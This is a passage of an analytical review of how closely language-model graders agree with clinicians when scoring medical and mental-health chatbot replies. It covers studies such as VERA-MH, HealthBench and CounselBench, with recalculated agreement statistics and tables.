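The paper's abstract reports agreement of 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 for the grader, which was GPT-4o in the main analysis. The 0.77 comes from comparing single clinicians with each other, while the 0.81 comes from comparing the grader with a consensus of three. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-4o agreed with clinicians better than they agreed with each other.

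The paper's counts allow a fairer comparison. Three clinicians rated each of the 450 cases (90 conversations times five dimensions). That gives three pairs of clinician ratings per case, or 1,350 in total, and 229 of those pairs differed. Pairing GPT-4o's rating with each clinician's also gives 1,350 pairs, and 232 of those differed.

| Comparison | Matching ratings |
| --- | --- |
| One clinician and another | 83.0% |
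| GPT-4o and one clinician | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o and the consensus | about 86% |
| One clinician and a consensus that includes that clinician | 91.5% |

*Calculated from the published counts, except the third figure, which is the agreement implied by an alpha of 0.81.*

GPT-4o agreed with a typical clinician almost exactly as well as another clinician did. Adding it to the panel as a rater also barely changed alpha, which went from 0.77 to 0.76. This is a good result for the grader, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees with clinicians better than they agree with each other.

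Bentley and colleagues also treat the psychologist's rating as an expert standard, but it is nearly the same as the consensus. In the 113 cases where the clinicians split two to one, the psychologist was in the minority only seven times, compared with about 38 expected if all three raters were equally reliable. The psychologist's label therefore matched the consensus in 443 of 450 cases, so the two middle columns of the first table report nearly the same test.

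The split cases also show that the counselors and therapists matched the psychologist on 86% of ratings but each other on only 76%. The 86% corresponds to an alpha of about 0.81, so GPT-4o, at 0.80, agreed with the psychologist about as well as a counselor or therapist did. The counts can't show whether the psychologists were more accurate or whether the training had taught everyone to rate as the psychologists did.

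### The "not relevant" rule

The five ratings of a conversation are not independent. If a rater finds no sign of suicide risk, they rate the first dimension "not relevant", and the other four automatically get the same rating. The last four also become "not relevant" when a rater decides that the chatbot flagged a risk that wasn't there. Two raters who agree that a conversation contains no risk therefore match on all five ratings because of one decision, and if they disagree about the risk, they can differ on all five.

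About 12% of the clinicians' ratings were "not relevant", so the rule could have moved the results in either direction. Bentley and colleagues checked this by removing the last four dimensions from every conversation in which at least one rater had triggered the rule. In a second check, they used ordinal alpha and left out "not relevant" ratings.

Across the two checks, the clinicians' alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, and GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians ranged from 0.71 to 0.79, so the rule clearly didn't create the agreement. But GPT-4o's figures were slightly lower than in the main analysis and the clinicians' were not, which is another reason not to conclude from GPT-4o's 0.81 and the clinicians' 0.77 that the grader did better. The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations, so the intervals already account for the overlap between dimensions.

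### Agreement between graders

Alpha among the four graders was 0.78. Pairwise values ranged from 0.73 (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 0.87 (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The last two agreed with each other more than either did with the clinicians' consensus, so they probably shared some interpretations of the rubric that the clinicians didn't. A developer who swapped one for the other would see stable scores and could mistake that stability for evidence that the scores were right.

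High agreement between repeat runs has a similar limitation. An alpha of 0.98 means that GPT-4o's ratings contain very little random error. Most of its disagreements with clinicians therefore recur on every run, and taking the majority rating from five runs would remove hardly any of its mistakes. The clinicians rated each conversation only once, so their consistency can't be compared with GPT-4o's.

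The raters were the developer's own trained staff, so the study can't show whether outside clinicians would reach 0.77 or whether a grader would agree with them as closely. An overall alpha also doesn't measure how many high-harm ratings a grader missed.

VERA-MH has also changed since the validation. The version that Belli and colleagues described in May 2026 uses narrow questions and has 100 user profiles instead of ten, but they still rely on the earlier study for evidence of agreement. The changes may well have improved the grader, but Bentley and colleagues list validation of later versions as future work.

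### Beating a low baseline

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* that their grader agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other. In their framework, SIM-VAIL, a language model plays users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania and tries to draw harmful replies from nine chatbots. A second model then scores the replies. For single exchanges (one user message and one reply), this grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was.

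To validate the grader, 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. The grader's scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, and two doctors' scores for the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Both figures are correlations with a single doctor's scores, so they can be compared fairly, unlike 0.81 and 0.77. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment.

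By the √r formula, a perfect grader would have reached a correlation of √0.41 = 0.64. The grader's correlation with the doctors' shared judgment was therefore about 0.49 ÷ 0.64 = 0.77, so it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in that judgment. That is useful for ranking replies, but it leaves a lot of room for error in the score of any single reply.

The grader's lead of 0.08 is uncertain. Only 104 exchanges had ratings from two or more doctors, and with so few, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.24 to 0.56. The grader's 0.49 is well inside that range.

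The choice of exchanges probably helped the grader too. Weilnhammer and colleagues picked similar numbers of exchanges at each of the grader's ten score levels so that the doctors would see the full range. This is sensible for testing a grader on harmful replies, which might otherwise be scarce, but it widens the spread of the grader's scores more than the spread of the doctors' scores. Suppose that in an ordinary sample the correlation would be 0.35 both between grader and doctor and between two doctors. If selection doubles the standard deviation of the grader's scores, then by the standard formulas for selected samples, the correlation rises to 0.60 between grader and doctor but only to 0.52 between doctors. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap of 0.08, even if the grader were no better than a doctor.

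The correlations also leave out differences in strictness, because the researchers subtracted each doctor's average from that doctor's scores before comparing them. As a result, the correlations can't show whether a 7 from a doctor means the same as a 7 from the grader. The doctors' single-rater ICC, a version that normally counts differences in strictness, was 0.31.

This study uses "clinician" broadly. The researchers recruited doctors through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and checked their medical licenses. Of the 27 doctors, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists, one was an anesthesiologist and 17 didn't give a specialty. Psychiatrists might have agreed with each other more, which would have raised the baseline, or they might have disagreed in the ways that Jafari and colleagues found.

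One psychiatrist scored 270 whole conversations and agreed well with Claude Opus 4.5, the grader at that level (a consistency ICC of 0.73). However, the psychiatrist was the paper's first author and had helped write the user profiles and choose the risk dimensions. No second psychiatrist scored the same conversations, so the 0.73 can't be compared with agreement between psychiatrists.

### MedHELM

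The grader's lead over clinicians is smaller in *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of medical language models, and the comparison is less fair. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) scored 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Twenty clinicians scored the same texts, with at least two on each. The ICC was 0.47 between the panel of models and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, describes the panel as notably outperforming the agreement between clinicians.

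The ICC of 0.47 compares the average of the three models with the average of the clinicians, whereas the ICC of 0.43 compares individual clinicians with each other. Both ICCs are for the average of two sets of scores. The Spearman–Brown formula converts them to single-rater values of 0.31 and 0.27.

If two clinicians correlate at 0.27, one clinician's scores should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of two others. The grader panel's 0.31 is slightly lower, so on a fair comparison the panel may have done a little worse than another clinician would have. This is only an approximation, partly because the 0.43 is an average over many pairs of clinicians, and a pair needed only two texts in common to be included.

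The sample is too small to show whether agreement is higher for the panel or for the clinicians. The intervals overlap, at 0.10 to 0.69 for the panel and 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians. The panel's agreement was higher on the answers to patients (0.63 against 0.52) but lower on the clinical notes (0.31 against 0.46).

### Leave-one-out tests

When the reference label is a consensus of clinicians, scoring each clinician against the consensus of the others can make the comparison fair. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, did this for hospital discharge summaries. Seven physicians and a panel of ten language models judged whether each AI-written summary contained three key facts about the patient. The study scored the panel's majority vote against the majority of all seven physicians, and each physician against the majority of the other six.

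For summaries written with GPT-4o, the grader panel's kappa was 0.81 and the physicians' average was 0.67. The comparison still favors the panel slightly, because a vote of seven is less noisy than a vote of six. If every physician were right 80% of the time, this advantage would be between one and two percentage points of agreement.

A baseline is harder to compute with three clinicians, because leaving one out leaves two, who may disagree. Dropping the cases where they disagree overstates how well clinicians agree. In Bentley and colleagues' data, the other two clinicians agreed in 1,121 of 1,350 comparisons, and the remaining clinician matched them in 90% of those. This 90% isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 86%, because GPT-4o was also scored on the cases where the clinicians disagreed.

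In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues solved this problem by adding a fourth physician. Their benchmark tests how well models interpret patients' laboratory reports in Chinese. The open model gpt-oss-120b was the grader and decided whether answers from the chatbot DeepSeek-V4-Pro met each of 1,296 criteria. Three senior physicians did the same without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's.

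The researchers scored the grader against the majority vote of the three physicians. They scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided the criteria on which those two disagreed. For met/not met verdicts, this gives the same label as a majority vote of the other two and the fourth physician, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The grader and each physician were therefore compared with the majority vote of three other people, provided that the fourth physician judged independently.

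The grader's macro F1 was 0.930 (0.915–0.945) and the physicians' average was 0.904 (0.888–0.919). Kappa was 0.86 for the grader and 0.81 for the physicians. The table breaks down macro F1 by what the criteria covered.

| Type of criterion | Grader (95% interval) | Average physician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical calculation | 0.968 (0.931–1.000) | 0.962 |
| Identifying relevant findings | 0.912 (0.845–0.966) | 0.873 |
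| Matching evidence to the case | 0.902 (0.849–0.947) | 0.871 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.873 (0.811–0.925) | 0.809 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 0.848 (0.789–0.902) | 0.801 |
| Detecting critical errors | 0.906 (0.825–0.970) | 0.930 |

The grader did better than the physicians on every criterion except critical errors, which are mistakes that could lead to harm. The interval for critical errors is wide, so the grader may have been as good as the physicians. Still, a safety team would least want a grader to fall behind on this kind of criterion, and the overall figure doesn't show the lower result.

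Zhao and colleagues warn against reading the higher scores on the two evidence criteria as an advantage for the grader. Physicians agreed least about applying evidence, and few answers met the criteria for matching the evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe the grader as an approximation of physicians' decisions under the tested rubric, not a substitute for them.

### Setting the pass mark

Researchers should decide how good a grader has to be before they see its scores, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. Grolleau and colleagues set a margin of 0.10 kappa in advance and used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the grader could be worse than a clinician by more than that margin. For the summaries written with GPT-4o, the grader panel was ahead by 0.15 (calculated before rounding), with an interval from −0.01 to 0.29. The lower end is well above −0.10, so the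 panel passed, but the interval doesn't quite rule out that a physician was better.

The paper's second result is less secure. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the panel was 0.02 ahead, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.15. The paper again reports a p-value below 0.001, but an interval that wide implies a p-value of about 0.04, which would only just pass a one-sided test at the usual 5% level.

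Zhao and colleagues' rule is easier to satisfy. They would accept the grader if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. The grader passed on the first condition. Under the second, a grader with a macro F1 of 0.86 and an interval from 0.81 to 0.91 would pass because the interval contains the physicians' average of 0.904. Oddly, a smaller study would make passing easier by widening the interval. A small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, which is preferable when a bad grader would have serious consequences. The team fixed its grading procedure on 1 May 2026, before evaluating the chatbots, but the acceptance rule isn't on its list of what it fixed.

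*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the leave-one-out idea into a general procedure that removes one human rater at a time and estimates how often the grader represents the remaining raters better than the removed person does. The grader gets a small allowance, written ε, because human ratings cost more. It wins against a person if its advantage is statistically significant after that allowance, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the people. With three clinicians, it must win against two.

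That test assumes that the same people rate every item, which is often impractical with clinicians. Bentley and colleagues, for example, rotated six clinicians so that three rated each conversation. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to such designs. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks whether agreement in the mixed panel is non-inferior to agreement in the all-human one. About 100 items were often enough. VERA-MH has nearly that many, with 90 conversations, and its clinicians' ratings are public, so someone could run the test on them now.

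A grader that passes any of these tests can stand in for one of the participating clinicians on the kind of material they rated. If those clinicians barely agree with each other, passing isn't much of an achievement. Passing on one task is also weak evidence that a grader will pass on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (September 2026) compared eight graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, with physicians on five clinical tasks. The best commercial model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on some tasks, but none of the eight matched it on all five, and different models fell short on different tasks.

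## What HealthBench's physician labels show about grader agreement

Most of the comparisons so far use a few hundred responses and a small group of clinicians. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, along with more than 60,000 physician verdicts on chatbot responses. Other researchers can use these verdicts to check how well physicians agree with each other and with language-model graders.

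### How HealthBench works

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them written by language models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark of a similar kind, summarize its design: 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. GPT-4.1, the original grader, reads the conversation, the response and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion as met or not met. The score for a response is

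score = (sum of points for all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

The invented rubric from earlier gives 5 points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts, 3 for a crisis resource and −4 for dismissing the user's feelings. A reply that only gives a crisis line scores 3 ÷ 8 = 0.38, and one that only dismisses the user's feelings scores −4 ÷ 8 = −0.50. Avoiding the dismissal earns nothing, unlike in the reward formula described earlier. A chatbot's overall score is its average over all conversations, with negative averages set to zero.

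*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the grader's instructions in full, and they settle some ambiguities. To meet a criterion with several parts, a response must satisfy all of them, but it doesn't need to include every example listed after "such as". When a criterion describes something undesirable, the grader must judge whether the response does it, so "not met" is the good verdict.

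### How often two physicians agree

In its meta-evaluation, OpenAI tested graders against physicians' labels on only 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across many conversations. The GPT-4.1 grader's macro F1 (the average of F1 for "met" and "not met") was 0.709 against the physicians. Between physicians, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, such as emergency referrals and seeking missing context. OpenAI concluded that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

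*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed the physician labels. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The 77.5% agreement is less impressive after correcting for chance. Two raters who each mark 77% of criteria as met would agree by chance on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 = 64.6% of cases. Kappa is then approximately (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) = 0.36, assuming that each case has two physicians and that they mark criteria as met equally often. About 6% of cases had three to five physicians, which makes disputes more likely. Counting disagreeing pairs of physicians instead of disputed cases raises kappa to about 0.38.

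The same figures imply that, out of 1,000 pairs of verdicts, both physicians chose "met" in about 657, both chose "not met" in 118, and they disagreed in 225. So when one physician marked a criterion as not met, the other agreed only 51% of the time. Macro F1 between physicians is about 0.68, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4.1, at 0.709, did about as well as a physician.

A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician in 77% of cases, almost exactly as often as another physician does, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

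Borgohain and Mariathas also quote the original HealthBench paper as reporting 55–75% agreement, both between physicians and between the grader and physicians. If that range means percent agreement, it is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which physicians agreed on 70% to 81% of cases, depending on the group of criteria. It looks more like macro F1 expressed as a percentage.

*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows why grader results should be reported separately for "met" and "not met" labels. The system's developers ran five graders on 6,853 of HealthBench's physician-labelled items. The largest open models were too lenient, matching physicians almost perfectly where they chose "met" but doing badly where they chose "not met". GPT-5 was too strict. The share of criteria it marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points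 lower than the physicians' share, so it disagreed with their labels on at least that percentage of items.

Matching physicians on HealthBench is a modest standard because the physicians agreed only moderately with each other. GPT-4.1 had a higher macro F1 in the study by Yan and colleagues (0.76) than on HealthBench, but it fell well short of the physicians in that study. The two studies used different criteria and responses, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4.1 looks as good as a physician on HealthBench largely because physicians agreed less there.

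Physician agreement also depends on which HealthBench cases are sampled. On one sample, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports 87.3% agreement for physicians and between 73.0% and 84.1% for automated graders. But 712 of the 838 physician comparisons come from cases rated by two physicians, and the sample included those cases only if the two agreed. The 87.3% figure is therefore too high a baseline for ordinary HealthBench cases, where physician agreement is about ten percentage points lower.

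### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in the met/not met labels to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to neither.

The physician's part, which measures how much physicians differ in general strictness, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often they choose "met". Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists differed much more. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven unusually strict, lenient or inconsistent physicians, but removing their votes lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

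The 2.4% is an intraclass correlation (ICC) that measures how much a verdict depends, on average, on which physician gave it, not how well physicians agree. A low value is therefore good. The paper's comparison with MedHELM's ICC of 0.43 is confusing, because that figure measures agreement between clinicians.

The remainder is also easy to misread. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as noise in the physicians' judgments, but their model has no term for the case itself. The 81.8% therefore includes real differences between responses, which physicians may well agree on. For yes/no labels, the variance due to disagreement is half the share of pairs that disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. That allows a rough split of the remainder:

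| Source of variation in the labels | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians' general strictness | 2.4% |
| Some criteria being easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Differences between responses that physicians agree on | about 22% |
| Other disagreement between physicians | about 60% |

*The last two rows are calculated from the published figures and add up to the 81.8%.*

Disagreement is still the largest share. The second row also shows that some of the physicians' agreement comes from easy criteria that most responses meet. For responses judged on the same criterion, the shares imply a kappa of about 0.26, compared with 0.36 overall.

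No physician rated the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the 60% reflects different views of a case and how much reflects physicians being inconsistent in their own ratings. That inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The small number of raters is another limitation. Exactly two physicians rated 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every dispute is a tie, with no majority to serve as a reference label. In a tie, a grader always agrees with one physician and disagrees with the other.

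### Missing information

Disputes were more common when the user's message left out something important. For 8,526 cases, HealthBench also records whether physicians found the conversation uncertain and why. Uncertainty is labeled reducible if it comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing that a follow-up question could clear up, and irreducible if it comes from medicine itself.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
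| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference to physician agreement, perhaps because physicians who agree that the evidence is unclear can also agree on whether a response admits it.

Borgohain and Mariathas emphasize that reducible uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variance in disputes and that most of the disagreement remains unexplained. The 3% is a poor guide to how much improving the test cases would help, because a factor can double the rate of disputes and still explain little of the variance. Each case is a single yes/no outcome that stays hard to predict. If every case had the same 22.5% chance of a dispute, no feature could explain any of the variance.

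A bigger concern is that missing information may not be the cause. HealthBench sorts its criteria by category as well as by theme, so physicians probably applied different criteria to the underspecified conversations, and the published comparison doesn't appear to adjust for that. Physicians may find it harder to judge whether a chatbot asked for enough context than whether it expressed enough doubt.

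If missing information causes the disagreement, test designers face a trade-off. They could increase agreement by giving simulated users fuller messages, but people in distress often write short, vague ones, so the more reliable test would measure an easier task than models often face in practice.

### Graders on criteria written for one conversation

HealthBench's score depends mostly on criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations, and the 34 consensus criteria may not represent them. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence on these conversation-specific criteria. It adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for Japan, leaving 1,022 criteria. Two physicians then independently judged whether a response from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 met each criterion.

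On the 911 items where both physicians had read the same text, they agreed 75.6% of the time, and kappa was 0.51. Percent agreement is slightly lower than on HealthBench, but kappa is much higher because of the difference in prevalence. About 48% of the criteria were met, so the physicians would have agreed by chance on 50% of items, compared with 65% on HealthBench.

The research team then settled the disagreements and used the resulting 997 labels to test nine grader configurations. The table shows the best configuration of each model. "No thinking" means the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. The last column shows how far the grader's scores for whole responses were above or below the reference, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

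| Grader | Macro F1 | Kappa | Average error in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 0.851 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.824 | 0.65 | −0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.59 | −0.22 |
| One physician and the other | 0.756 | 0.51 | – |

All nine grader configurations scored above the 0.756 that the two physicians reached when compared with each other. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that the graders had an easier test, because they were scored against settled labels rather than one physician's verdicts. Against those same labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader, though their own verdicts had helped determine the labels.

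A fairer estimate lies in between. If the final labels are right and physicians make errors independently, two physicians who agree on 75.6% of items must each be right on about 86% of them (0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76). The best graders matched the final labels on about 85% of items, and GPT-6.1-Sol matched them on about 80%. So the best graders were probably about as accurate as one physician, and GPT-6.1-Sol was somewhat less accurate.

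Hisada and colleagues also checked graders against HealthBench's original English labels for 52 of the conversations. In this sample of only 412 items, the graders no longer appeared to outperform the physicians. The graders' macro F1 was between 0.667 and 0.674, and the physicians' was 0.728.

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better graders, so a developer can't assume that upgrading the grader will improve agreement with clinicians. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a single graphics processor, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5. Its macro F1 fell to between 0.820 and 0.825 when it reasoned before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues found something similar with 82,500 verdicts from each of two separate groups of physicians. GPT-5.1's macro F1 averaged 0.759 across the two groups, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 0.777 without special training and 0.826 after training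 on physicians' verdicts.

Model graders were often too strict. All nine of Hisada and colleagues' configurations scored responses lower on average than the reference did. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. By contrast, nearly every grader in the MentalAlign-70k and SIRI-2 studies, which used rating scales, was too generous.

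The physicians' agreement also depended on which chatbot they were rating, as it did for the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. Macro F1 between Zheng and colleagues' two groups was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's responses and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's. Zheng and colleagues found that cases with low agreement often involved plausible responses that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

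### Stable rankings and unstable verdicts

Hisada and colleagues graded 18 chatbots twice, once with a plain machine translation of HealthBench and once with the version adapted for Japan. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.82, which is the share of chatbot pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. About 139 of the 153 pairs were therefore in the same order under both versions.

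Many individual verdicts still changed. To isolate the effect of the criteria, the researchers graded identical responses under both versions in the 44 conversations that needed no adaptation. Verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had changed. They also flipped on 7.3% of the criteria whose text had not changed, which reflects the grader's inconsistency when it repeats the same task. The new text therefore accounts for roughly ten of the 17.7 percentage points. Some of these flips came from wording alone, since verdicts flipped on 10.7% of the criteria that the team had only retranslated. The rate was 25.5% for criteria adapted to Japanese healthcare.

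Rankings can stay the same even when individual verdicts flip, because most flips cancel out. If 177 of 1,000 verdicts flip and each is equally likely to go either way, the number of criteria met typically changes by about 13 (the square root of 177), or 1.3 percentage points. The 18 chatbots' overall scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.63, so a change of that size rarely affects their order.

Averages can hide serious errors in this way. In one conversation, a Brazilian user had chest pain, and the emergency criterion worth the most points required the response to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 responses met the translated criterion, but 48 did after the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119. A criterion for crisis conversations that names a particular hotline could similarly mark down a chatbot for giving the correct number for the user's country. Hisada and colleagues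 replaced American helplines with a Japanese support service, although scores in the psychological-support conversations hardly changed overall.

Different graders also tend to produce nearly the same ranking. Flathers and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 20 chatbots on HealthBench's mental-health conversations. Tau between each pair of graders' rankings was between 0.93 and 0.95. But Gemini was much more lenient than the other two. If a developer required a score of at least 0.60 before release, 13 of the 20 chatbots would pass with Gemini as the grader, one would pass with GPT-4.1, and none would pass with Claude Haiku.

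A lenient grader can also appear to favor its own developer's models. Gemini scored Google's chatbots 0.12 higher than the other graders did, but it also scored other companies' chatbots higher, and correcting for this leniency reduced the difference to 0.006. Some other graders do show favoritism on HealthBench. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4B overrated its own responses by nearly 11 points, which is enough to change a ranking.

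Even a stable ranking doesn't show that a grader can flag individual responses, because errors on those have no chance to cancel out.

### Mental-health conversations in HealthBench

HealthBench doesn't label its conversations by medical specialty, so it's hard to tell from a chatbot's overall score how it handles mental health. Flathers and colleagues used language models to search for conversations about mental health, and three clinicians then decided which to include. They found 610, or 12.2% of the total. The largest group, 112 conversations, was about mental health during pregnancy and after birth. Only 19 were about suicide or self-harm.

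The three clinicians judged the conversations' topics but didn't grade the chatbots' responses. The study therefore shows that three graders agree with each other on the ranking, but not that any of them agrees with clinicians on mental health. Borgohain and Mariathas compared dispute rates across specialties and found no significant difference between any two after correcting for 300 comparisons. This is weak evidence that psychiatry is typical, because a language model assigned the specialties and some groups were small.

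Researchers could calculate agreement for mental health without collecting new ratings, because the list of HealthBench's 610 mental-health conversations and the physicians' labels are both public. The labels cover 3,671 conversations. If mental-health topics are as common among these as in HealthBench as a whole, about 450 would be relevant, which is enough for a useful estimate. Only about 14 would concern suicide or self-harm, which is far too few to estimate agreement on those topics separately.

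Until then, the closest evidence comes from groups of criteria that resemble those used for people in crisis. Physicians disputed 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, compared with 22.5% overall. They disputed 30.0% of cases about seeking context, the highest rate of any group. A clinician rating a reply to a suicidal user has to judge both whether the chatbot asked enough and whether it urged the user toward help firmly enough. Disagreement could well be at least as common about such replies, especially if the user only hints at the risk. But HealthBench's raters were physicians from many fields, and mental-health clinicians who trained together on a narrower rubric might agree much better, as those in Bentley and colleagues' study did.

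The criteria can also be wrong. Hisada and colleagues found that about a third of the problems their reviewers flagged came from the original HealthBench. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression asks when to take her antidepressant to feel less groggy. One criterion gives 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose if she feels increasingly tired. Another takes away 10 points for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. The contradiction apparently arose when HealthBench combined criteria from several physicians. A grader that agreed with physicians on both criteria could therefore reward and penalize the chatbot for the same advice.

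## Why graders depart from clinicians

A grader and a clinician can apply the same rubric to the same reply and still reach different verdicts. The remedy depends on the cause. Researchers can rewrite a vague criterion, for example, but better wording won't help much if the grader favors replies from its own model family.

### Vague criteria

Agreement can differ greatly between criteria in the same study. Reese and colleagues (2026) studied replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. They took 16 descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations from the clinical literature and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite them as user messages. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 each answered all 16, producing 64 replies.

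Two people judged every reply on seven yes/no criteria and settled their disagreements by discussion. They had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study measures agreement with well-briefed laypeople.

| Comparison | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| One human rater and the other | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human consensus | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B and the human consensus | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 and the human consensus | 0.56 |
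| Majority vote of the three graders and the human consensus | 0.74 |

Kappa was 1.00 for Gemini and 0.97 for the majority vote when they judged whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote's kappa was only 0.34 for whether the reply embellished the delusion.

The wording of the two criteria probably explains much of this gap. The referral criterion lists what counts as professional help (a therapist, a doctor, a helpline) and what doesn't (family, friends, support groups), so the grader only has to check for something on the list. The embellishment criterion covers anything that encourages or expands on the delusion. One of its examples is the sentence "These feelings of being secretly tested or watched can be really distressing", which counts as expanding on the delusion if the user never mentioned being watched. But another criterion allows acknowledging the user's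 emotions, so the grader has to detect when a sympathetic sentence adds a new detail.

Reese and colleagues also blame the criterion's abstractness, but a kappa of 0.34 on 64 replies is hard to interpret. It would mean about 21 disagreements if the consensus and the majority vote each found embellishment in half the replies, but only about six if each found it in five replies. The two people may also have found embellishment hard to judge, but the paper reports their agreement only for all seven criteria together.

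Earlier studies that Reese and colleagues cite fit the same explanation. Park and colleagues used broad criteria and a ten-point scale, and found very little agreement between graders and people. Moore and colleagues wrote a separate yes/no question for each user message, and the two people who checked their GPT-4o grader reached a kappa of 0.96. Questions this specific are easy to agree on, but someone has to write a new one for every test message.

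A rubric can also turn a small difference in interpretation into a large difference in labels. In VERA-MH, the worst failure on a dimension determines that dimension's label, so one item can change the label from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". In the validation by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians split between those two labels in 63 of their 229 disagreements, more than between any other two. In the most common mismatch between GPT-4o and a clinician, GPT-4o also chose "high potential for harm" and the clinician chose "best practice".

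### Leniency and missed harms

Even a clear criterion doesn't help if the grader misses the problem. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this against a panel of 100 mental-health professionals. The study used 100 questions from a public counseling forum, each with four answers, three from chatbots and one from a therapist on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source. Agreement among them (alpha) was between 0.72 and 0.83 on the five qualities they rated on a scale.

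| Source of answers | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| Forum therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.56 |

*Average ratings by the professionals.*

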